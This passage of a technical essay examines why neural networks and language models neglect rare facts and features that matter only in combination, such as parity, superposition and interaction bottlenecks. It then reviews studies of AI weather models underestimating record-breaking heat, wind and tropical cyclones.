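The membership theorem suggests why noticing could be difficult. If a model gives some falsehoods exactly the same confidence as facts, searching only when confidence is low will miss those falsehoods. In practice, models can partly predict where they will fail. *Search2Skill* (2026) reports that four Qwen3 models started a search 27–36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also search when no search could help, and that irrelevant results can make them less likely to say they don't know.

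A developer could require a search for every scholarly reference instead of relying on the model's confidence, but a model can still search and then cite something it didn't find. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial models, and agents that search repeatedly before writing a report, invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

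None of these studies compares rare and common topics with and without search, so none directly tests whether search offsets the effect of a topic's rarity. Repeating Smith and colleagues' test on the same 24 topics with a search tool would test this, and even the rarest topic has enough real works to fill a list of ten.

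## Features that matter only in combination

The facts that smaller language models left out were rare. A model can also miss a pattern that occurs every day if it depends on several features that predict nothing on their own.

Suppose a canal overflows whenever exactly one of its two gates is open, and stays within its banks when both are open or both are closed. Each gate is open half the time, independently of the other. Someone who checks only the first gate learns nothing, because the chance of an overflow is 50% whether that gate is open or closed. The second gate alone is just as useless, but someone who checks both knows the outcome for certain. With Y for the outcome and A and B for the gates, the mutual information in bits is

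I(Y;A) = 0, I(Y;B) = 0, I(Y;A,B) = 1.

Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. With k gates it becomes parity, where the outcome depends on whether the number of open gates is odd or even. Anyone who knows the state of every gate but one still has no idea whether the canal will overflow.

The dam operator gained the most from her first bit of attention to each plan, and less from each later bit. Here the first gate is useless until the learner also has the second, so a learner that tried the features one at a time and kept those that helped would discard both.

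Rational inattention alone does not predict that a capacity-limited learner will drop the interaction. An agent penalized for mutual information can observe only whether the gates match, which uses one bit and tells it all it needs to know. If a learner does drop the interaction, the cause must be how it stores the combination or how it finds it.

### Rules and look-up tables

A learner can store any interaction among k yes-or-no features in a table with 2^k entries, one for each combination. That is about a million entries for 20 features and 1.1 trillion for 40. Models stored 2 bits per parameter in the case of fictional biographies. At that rate, with one bit per entry, the table would take up about 500,000 parameters for 20 features and 550 billion for 40.

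Each entry is also rarely useful. With ten fair, independent binary features, any particular combination comes up about once in a thousand cases, so storing its entry reduces log loss by as much per bit as storing any other fact that comes up that often. A model can therefore neglect an interaction that affects every case, because the table splits it into many rare facts, each of which may fall below the model's frequency cutoff.

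Parity avoids this problem because the learner only needs to store which features count. If 9 of 18 features count, there are 48,620 possible sets, so picking out the right one takes about 16 bits. The obstacle for parity is finding the rule. Most tables have no such short description, so capacity can be an obstacle for interactions in general.

Training adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the loss. When no feature predicts anything alone, giving one slightly more weight barely changes the loss, so training gets almost no signal about which features matter. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites a lower bound on the order of n^k training examples for standard gradient methods to learn the parity of k unknown features out of n. With 100 features, the bound is roughly 10,000 examples for a pair and a million for a group of three.

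### Attention to combinations

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an agent makes several connected choices and can learn about any combination of the variables that affect them. In *Choice Simplification*, Kőszegi and Matějka (2020) consider a consumer who decides how much to spend on two goods, such as restaurant dinners and plays, but is unsure how much she would enjoy each. Let these two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, be independent with variance 1. The parameter θ, between −1 and 1, is positive if the goods are substitutes and negative if they are complements.

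Once she has made the best use of what she knows, her expected loss from the remaining uncertainty is

¼·[Var(x₁ − x₂)/(1 − θ) + Var(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + θ)].

For substitutes, the first term has the larger weight. If she learns that she would prefer the play, she can move money from dinners to plays. Learning that she would enjoy both more than usual is less useful, because each extra dinner makes a play less worthwhile.

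The difference and the sum are the eigenvectors of this problem, which means that errors about one do not affect the loss from errors about the other. When both are rescaled to have variance 1, their eigenvalues are 1/(2(1 − θ)) and 1/(2(1 + θ)). The eigenvalue Λ measures how much harm uncertainty in that direction does. If information costs λ per nat, she studies each direction until its remaining variance is

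min(1, λ/(2Λ)).

When θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the difference has an eigenvalue of 1, and she reduces its variance to 0.4. The sum has an eigenvalue of one third, and the formula would put its variance at 1.2, which is more than she started with, so she learns nothing about it. She therefore moves money between dinners and plays but never changes the total. Kőszegi and Matějka offer this as an explanation of why people keep fixed budgets for categories such as entertainment. If λ fell below about 0.67, she would also study the sum. For complements with θ = −0.5, she studies the sum and ignores the difference, so she always buys the two goods in equal amounts.

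This consumer neglects a combination because errors about it do her little harm. She would miss a change that made both goods more enjoyable, but she would tend to notice changes of the same size if one good became more enjoyable and the other less. Kőszegi and Matějka concede that real people probably can't obtain information about any combination they like. A neural network is also less flexible than this consumer, because it has to build its combinations during training.

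### Features that share storage

A network also has to fit the features themselves into limited space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature counted 0.7 times as much in the loss as the one before it. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the five most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other 15. When the features were usually absent, it kept more of them by letting their representations overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

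The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, encoded in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. The network decodes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, and it reconstructs either one perfectly if the other is absent. But if both are present at full strength, h is zero, and the output is the same as if neither were present.

Storing two features in one number is still a good use of the space. Suppose the features are equally important, each is present independently with probability p, and its strength when present is uniform between 0 and 1. Sharing the number gives an average squared error of p²/3, while dropping one feature gives about p/3. At p = 1%, sharing produces a hundredth of the error, all of it from the one case in 10,000 where both features occur.

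*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) works out how a network should divide its dimensions among features. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension dedicated to it, between 0 and 1. The best division follows the dam operator's rule, so features get no capacity if the first small amount would be worth too little.

In their example, the network has to predict a weighted sum of squared features, with weights vᵢ. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally very large. For k above 3, the network ignores a feature if

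vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1),

where λ is now the marginal value of capacity, and gives it a full dimension if vᵢ is above λ. At k = 11, features with weights between λ/5 and λ share dimensions. At k = 3 or below, no features share, and each gets all or nothing.

The features in this task don't interact, but sharing makes the network's output include products of unrelated features, which Scherlis and colleagues call "hallucinated correlations". Limited capacity can therefore add false interactions to a network's output as well as leave out real ones.

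### What larger models do with rare features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) revises part of this account by comparing two regimes in a similar toy model. Under weak superposition, the network represents the common features and drops the rare ones. Under strong superposition, it represents all of them with some overlap, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width.

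They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each word fragment in the vocabulary as a feature. The part of the loss that depended on size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 that strong superposition predicts. If the models had dropped rare word fragments, the loss would have fallen much more slowly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks drop some features even when all are equally common and important, while wide networks represent all of them.

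So large models probably represent even the rarest features of this kind, but with interference, rather than omitting them. This result concerns only vocabulary. A model can represent every word in a sentence about an obscure dam without having stored when the dam failed, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that models leave out rare facts.

The toy models also assumed that features occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear together in internet text. The networks arranged words that tended to occur together so that their overlap helped to reconstruct them. So whether two features cancel or reinforce each other depends on how often they occurred together in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner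 directions of their own, but ordinary log loss does not reward a network for providing them.

### Which interactions networks encode

To use two features together, a model must do more than store each one. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly trained networks combine pairs of inputs, such as two patches of an image. They left m of the other patches visible, hid the rest, and measured how much the second patch changed the first one's contribution to the output. They averaged this over different choices of the m patches and called m the order of the interaction.

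Networks encoded low-order and high-order interactions strongly, but middle-order ones weakly. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of this work, found the same U-shape in image, text and 3D-shape models and in networks trained on tabular data. Interactions were strong when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the inputs were visible, and weakest when about half were.

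Deng and colleagues blame the training signal. With n inputs, they derive a learning strength proportional to

(n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m),

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of possible contexts of size m. With 12 inputs, there is one context of size zero and 252 of size five. Different contexts push the parameters in different directions, and the pushes largely cancel. At m = 5, the signal is only about 3% as strong as at m = 0.

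Adding a term to the loss that rewarded interactions of a chosen order could also shift the pattern. This suggests that the networks had the capacity for interactions of intermediate order but that ordinary training did not produce them.

The theory's close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks, because Deng and colleagues replaced the number of inputs with a much smaller "effective" number. The measure may also exaggerate the dip. It averages over contexts before taking the size of the effect, so an interaction that is strongly positive in some contexts and strongly negative in others can look weak.

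### Functions that depend on every input

Parity is an extreme case of dependence on context, because changing any one input bit reverses the answer. Hahn and Rofin studied it in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) using average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change a yes-or-no answer if flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs. For 25 bits, the average sensitivity is 25 for parity, about 4 for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

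Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can compute parity in principle. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long inputs, any transformer that does so is so fragile that tiny random changes to its parameters ruin its answers. Training therefore has to find parameters within a very small region. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length. Fragility rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little for three less sensitive functions.

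Storage and learning are not entirely separate problems. If a solution fails after a tiny change to its parameters, those parameters have to be precise, and precision takes bits. Parity may therefore take up more of a transformer's capacity than its short written rule suggests.

In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers filled in the missing cases with a less sensitive function than the true one, especially when they had fewer examples. A model trained on an incomplete record may similarly predict that an untried combination will turn out much like the familiar ones.

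Working in steps removes most of the difficulty. A transformer can keep a running answer and update it one bit at a time, so each step is only an exclusive-or of two bits. With this method, fragility stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) has since added theoretical support, deriving a much more favourable guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps than without them. Working in steps is a form of attention on the spot, but the model still has to have learned which steps to take.

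### Simple statistics first

Networks also learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that image classifiers first rely on averages and on correlations between pairs of pixels, and use more complex statistics only later.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing photographs of one class, such as aeroplanes, so that the averages and pairwise correlations of their pixels matched those of another class, such as birds. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited photographs to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. By the end of training, this figure had often fallen below 10%.

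They found a similar order in the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models first became good at predicting artificial text that matched only the frequencies of individual word fragments, and then at text that also matched the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models later got worse at both for a while.

In the image experiments, network size made very little difference to these curves. If limited capacity caused the delay, larger networks should have moved on to complex statistics noticeably sooner. The order of learning seems to come mainly from training, so a network whose training stops early will lack interactions it had the capacity to learn.

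### Too little capacity or too little training

Training the same network on the same data for longer separates the two causes more directly. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) includes this comparison for a transformer learning the parity of 9 of the bits in 18-bit strings.

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
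| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples, the transformer was no better than guessing after 10,000 steps but perfect after 100,000, so it clearly had enough capacity. Anyone who tested it only after 10,000 steps could have wrongly concluded that the rule was too complex for a network of its size.

With 2,400 training examples, the network built something like a look-up table. It memorised over 2,000 bits of answers, although the rule behind them takes only about 16 bits, and the table was almost useless for new strings. A network can therefore use its capacity very inefficiently and still score almost perfectly on its training data.

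Paren also trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, with about one thirty-fifth as many parameters as the transformer. Given 80,000 examples and at most 10,000 steps, it reliably learned parity on strings of up to 22 bits, while the transformer failed at 18. This shows that size alone did not decide the outcome, but the two networks also differed in learning rate and other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their designs.

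In the biography experiments, by contrast, longer training did little for the small models, but increasing their size helped. That pattern is better evidence of limited capacity, although forgetting could produce it too. Some of Paren's results are ambiguous. On 22-bit strings, the transformer reached only 70% on new examples after 300,000 steps, and it is unclear whether more steps or more parameters would have helped.

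Easier cues can also interfere with learning a feature that matters only in combination. In another experiment, Paren combined five weak features, each of which matched the answer 60% of the time, with one strong feature that always matched it. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time, so the strong feature alone is a better predictor than all five together. With 8,000 examples, the perceptron and the transformer both fitted the training data almost perfectly but had trouble using the strong feature once it was a parity on ten or more bits. Fresh examples throughout training helped the perceptron, but the transformer often did worse.

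### Disasters that need several failures

Many disasters happen only when several things go wrong together. Suppose a town floods only if its main pump, its backup pump and its floodgate all fail on the same day, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the town floods on one day in a million.

Now suppose that a severe storm disables all three on one day in a thousand. On other days they fail independently, just often enough to keep each one's overall failure rate at 1%.

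| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump fails | 1% | 1% |
| Both pumps fail | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| All three fail, and the town floods | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a flood if the main pump has failed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

A model that stored only three separate failure rates and multiplied them could understate the danger a thousandfold if the failures shared a cause. The power failures at Fukushima shared a cause, an earthquake and the tsunami it set off.

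Over 10,000 days, the two pumps would fail together about once if they were independent and about 11 times if they had a shared cause. A model that tracked pairs could therefore detect the shared cause before all three safeguards had failed together. But this would improve its log loss very little, since raising the estimated chance of a flood from one in a million to the correct one in a thousand would reduce the loss by only about 0.0085 bits a day.

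This kind of disaster should be easier to learn than parity, because each failure gives some warning by itself. The main difficulty is that examples are rare. If failures are independent, 9,999 out of 10,000 main-pump failures end harmlessly, and a model could reasonably learn to treat a failed pump as a minor event.

The toy models of shared storage also suggest that a network may store two failures in the same dimension if they almost never coincided in the training data, and that the two may then cancel when they do coincide. If a new kind of storm disabled both pumps, such a network could represent the day as one on which both pumps were working. Elhage and colleagues' networks were tiny, so researchers would have to look for this effect in large models to learn how serious it is.

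## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Weather forecasting is a real case of the problem that the imaginary pumps and floodgates illustrate. Extreme weather is rare and harmful, and anyone can check a forecast against the actual weather a few days later.

AI weather models usually forecast 6 to 24 hours ahead in one step, then use their own output as input to forecast further. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Most developers use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Training often minimises the squared or absolute error, averaged over the globe.

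That average gives tropical cyclones little weight. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations. Even if squared errors were ten times as large there as elsewhere, a model that learned to forecast cyclones perfectly would reduce its total loss by less than 5%. Squared error penalises large misses heavily, since an error of 20 metres per second adds 100 times as much to the loss as an error of 2, but an error over a city adds no more than the same error over empty ocean.

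### Training without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how the AI weather model FourCastNet performs when its training data contain no strong storms. They trained it on several versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was complete. Another left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above. A control version was the same size as the reduced one but kept all the strong storms. For each version, they trained five copies of the network from different random starts and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

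In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began from a storm that was already very strong, the network trained without such storms predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in its training data. Yet this network did about as well as the others on storm tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

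### Records that models missed

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on naturally occurring record-breaking events. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Conditions in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can account for many cases because it covers many grid cells and lasts for days.

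Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if something capped their forecasts near the local record.

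In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted misses and false alarms for 2022 at lead times of one to ten days. The false-alarm figures below follow from the ratios they published.

| Model | Heat records missed | False heat alarms per 100 actual records | Wind records missed | False wind alarms per 100 actual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
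| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 99 | 62% | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 30 | 91% | 19 |
| Aurora | 73% | 11 | 90% | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 18 | 96% | 14 |

The AI models missed far more records than HRES but raised far fewer false alarms. HRES therefore scores best when only the occasions when a record fell are counted. When false alarms are also counted, Aurora was generally best, although that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town might want misses penalised more heavily than false alarms.

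Biegert and colleagues also found that the forecasts of all four models contained similar amounts of information about the extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference in scores came from how often each model forecast a value beyond the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared models after statistically recalibrating their forecasts, and found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. So these models often respond to the signs of an extreme event, but forecast values that are too moderate.

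### Why good forecasts fall short on extreme days

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome will fall short on days chosen because they turned out to be extreme. The growing error therefore doesn't by itself show that the models have a cap.

Suppose a forecaster can predict 90% of the variance in a town's temperature, which follows a normal distribution. On days that turn out 10 degrees above average, her best forecasts average 9 degrees above, because part of the heat was unpredictable. On days that turn out 15 degrees above average, her forecasts average 13.5 degrees above, so the shortfall grows from 1 degree to 1.5. Nobody could have forecast better with the same information.

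However, this doesn't explain why HRES fell short by less. HRES produces one possible outcome rather than an average. If it used the same information as the forecaster, its random departures from her average would be unrelated to those of the actual weather, so its forecasts would also average 9 and 13.5 degrees. HRES must have used better information about the records, exaggerated extremes in general, or benefited from how the comparison was set up. It did exaggerate heat, forecasting about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred in 2022, but its totals for cold and wind records were close to correct.

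The results also depended on the reference data used to measure errors. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. Two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES did best when it was the operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference. The evidence that these AI models underestimate extremes is therefore considerably stronger for wind than for temperature.

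### Dubai's rain and storms from other oceans

A record-breaking event in one region may resemble an event that has already happened elsewhere. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the heaviest rainfall in the region's training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, the study of the Dubai forecasts, attributes this success to similar weather systems in other regions of the training data. It calls this transfer between regions "translocation". A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

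Sun and colleagues had tested the same idea by removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. This also worked to some extent for the North Atlantic.

Training events must resemble a record-breaking event in more than a single measurement to help a model forecast it. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many very low pressures, from storms at higher latitudes. These did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, because contrasts between warm and cold air drive the higher-latitude storms, whereas heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones. Likewise, the dam operator's plan for normal times helped in a flood only if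 the right actions in the two situations were closely correlated.

Counting local records therefore overstates how much of the weather is new to a global model. It can also miss unfamiliar events that break no record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks between 2020 and 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

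### Better tracks, but weak winds

Newer AI models produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they ran or collected about 50 forecasts of 15 days per model and compared them with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

The track forecasts were scored by how densely an ensemble's predicted positions clustered around the storm's real position. FGN, a model from Google DeepMind, beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable tracks. Based on the difference in average scores, FGN typically gave the real position about 2.5 times the probability density that IFS-ENS did. A version of GenCast, another DeepMind model, beat IFS-ENS on 78% of the storms. Both AI models improved on IFS-ENS by a larger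 percentage around cyclones than over the whole globe, the opposite of what one would expect if they had neglected cyclones in general.

The AI ensembles still underestimated the strongest winds, especially at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. Their forecasts also had too little spread at medium lead times, so the real wind too often fell outside the forecast range. The test included only storms that had formed, so it did not cover false alarms about storms that never formed.

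Cyclones with lower central pressure tend to have stronger winds, and FGN and GenCast reproduced this relation well. The rank correlation between a storm's lowest pressure and its strongest wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. FGN reproduced the relation even though its training loss scored each variable at each place separately, and so never directly rewarded the right combination of wind and pressure.

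FourCastNet, an older model, did worse on a stricter test. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind around a cyclone should balance the change in pressure with distance from the centre. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong storms. A model can therefore rank storms correctly even when the wind and pressure it forecasts inside each one are inconsistent with each other.

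More recent results on storm strength are better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that forecasts the track, strength and size of tropical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it matched the accuracy of leading operational models while giving at least one more day of warning, on average. Adding its predictions to a consensus forecast, which combines several models, made that forecast substantially more accurate. These results are averages over many storms, so they are weaker evidence about the strongest ones.

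### Limited capacity or missing examples

AI weather models have to compress their data. Even just seven variables, recorded every 12 hours for forty years on a quarter-degree grid, come to about 200 billion numbers. GenCast has about 57 million parameters, or one for every 3,700 of those numbers. But this doesn't show that the model leaves out strong storms.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues points to missing examples rather than limited capacity. The networks were identical in size and design, and they forecast Category 5 storms fairly well as long as their training data included strong storms. The control networks, trained on an equally small dataset, show that the amount of data was not the problem. If storms and ordinary weather had been competing for scarce capacity, learning the storms should have made ordinary forecasts worse, but the scores were similar, though a very small decline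 might not have shown up. This is Sims's case of missing information, in which extra capacity would not help.

Even the networks trained on all the data made strong storms somewhat too weak, so missing examples can't be the only cause. Pangu-Weather's trouble with sudden turns is also ambiguous, since a model would neglect rare tracks if it lacked capacity or if it had seen too few of them to learn the pattern.

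The largest model that Chalumeau and colleagues compared was not consistently the best. FourCastNet 3 has 711 million parameters, over 12 times as many as GenCast, and both were trained on ERA5. GenCast located 62% of storms more accurately and had 3–5% lower error around cyclones for most of the forecast period, while FourCastNet 3 predicted peak winds more accurately for about the first six days. The two models also differ in design, and GenCast runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect of capacity. A better test would train one design at several sizes on the same data and check whether extra parameters reduce errors on the strongest storms faster than errors on ordinary weather.

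### A loss that rewards averages

Suppose a storm with winds of 60 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast of 60 for one town and zero for the other is right half the time and wrong about both towns otherwise, so its total squared error averages 3,600. A forecast of 30 for both towns always has a total squared error of 1,800. Squared error therefore favours forecasting a moderate wind in both towns, even though that outcome is impossible.

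If this is why models underestimate extremes, those trained to forecast a range of outcomes should do better. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four such models against IFS-ENS on records set in 2022. Their score covered only forecasts and outcomes beyond the old record, and it counted both misses and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI models' errors were 18–34% lower than those of IFS-ENS for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse than IFS-ENS.

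The advantage grew to 55–62% for heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local maximum for that calendar month. But only 28 such cases occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms, because IFS-ENS had forecast these extremes about eight times too often. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, the release of FGN in this test, had an error 18% higher than that of IFS-ENS when the score covered the whole forecast distribution. On the cases of equally extreme cold that occurred, its error beyond the record was about half that of IFS-ENS.

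Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found a clearer AI advantage for heat. The AI ensembles beat IFS-ENS in every region and at every lead time tested, and missed fewer records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. Earlier rankings had reversed with the choice of reference, but station readings don't depend on either ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis in the same way.

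Given these results, the loss is a good explanation for much of the early models' trouble with temperature. But the results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in design and training data. A loss that rewards averages also doesn't explain why FGN and GenCast still produce peak winds that are too weak, since both forecast a range of outcomes.

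Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason not to attribute every failure of AI weather models to the loss. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and spread to larger scales (the butterfly effect). The models lack this effect, and one suggestion was that training on averages removes it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on a simple mathematical system with large, slow variables and small, fast ones, using the same squared-error loss throughout. Errors grew rapidly when the training data included the small scales and short time steps, but not when the data left them out.

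The omission improved the forecasts. In the simple system, networks trained on complete data made errors about seven times as large on the slow variables. Similarly, Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version stays skilful for 9.3 days, but its one-hour version for only 2.0 days. Leaving out detail can therefore help predict large-scale weather, although the people who prepared the data, not the network, chose to leave it out. This experiment didn't test whether the omission also weakens the forecast peak winds of cyclones.

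### Reference data that understate peak winds

ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would too. The developers of FGN and GenCast tried to improve on this by fine-tuning the ERA5-trained models on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' winds were stronger than ERA5's but still too weak, and that the overall distribution of their winds and pressures remained closer to ERA5 than to the analysis. They suggest that the ERA5 training may still influence the models, but they did not test this by retraining them.

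The results from WeatherNext Cyclones are more encouraging. Its developers trained it on a historical database of cyclones as well as on global analyses, and it produced leading forecasts of storm strength from inputs far coarser than those of regional models. The coarse data therefore contain more information about a storm's strength than researchers had recognised, and a model can use it when the training data include suitable targets. This weakens the argument that the network or its grid must be too small to represent strong storms, although it doesn't show how much the database contributed by itself.

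### Producing rare storms on purpose

Some researchers use AI models to search for rare weather instead of waiting for it to occur. The simplest way is to run more forecasts. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 500, an ensemble of 50 forecasts has about a 10% chance of including it. An ensemble of 1,000, which WeatherNext Cyclones can produce, has an 86% chance. These figures are correct only if the model gives the outcome the right probability.

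Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022. They used gradient descent to make small changes to it until an AI weather model forecast that the storm would hit the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The forecast storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to it. The method can supply a worst case for an emergency plan but not its probability, and the model's grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

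*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested whether a generative model, StormGen, could go beyond its training data. The researchers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. Given each storm's initial rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms, StormGen produced many storms in the excluded range. This result is more encouraging than FourCastNet's, but the task was easier because the setting specified an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict one from the weather conditions.

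To estimate probabilities, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, divided the growth of a cyclone into stages of falling pressure. Whenever a simulation reached a stage, they launched many new simulations from that point and recorded how many reached the next. If a storm has a one-in-three chance of passing each of four stages, only one simulation in 81 will pass them all, but a simulation launched at any stage has a one-in-three chance of reaching the next. Multiplying the four chances together, and then by the rate at which storms enter the first stage, gives the rate of fully formed cyclones.

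The sampling method was applied to 98 starting states from the 2022 Atlantic season. It was 3 times as efficient as ordinary simulation when conditions favoured cyclones, and 140 times as efficient when they were least favourable. The estimates agreed closely with direct counts from the same AI model, which supports the sampling method but can't show that the model forms cyclones as often as the real atmosphere does. The model's one-degree grid is also too coarse to represent storms of Category 3 or above properly.

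In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated extremes with a physics-based model and used an AI model only to forecast which simulations would produce them. They ran 400 simulations of summer weather in PlaSim, a simplified climate model. At regular intervals, the AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. Using a form of importance sampling, the algorithm copied those, stopped others, and adjusted the simulations' weights so that the final probabilities remained correct.

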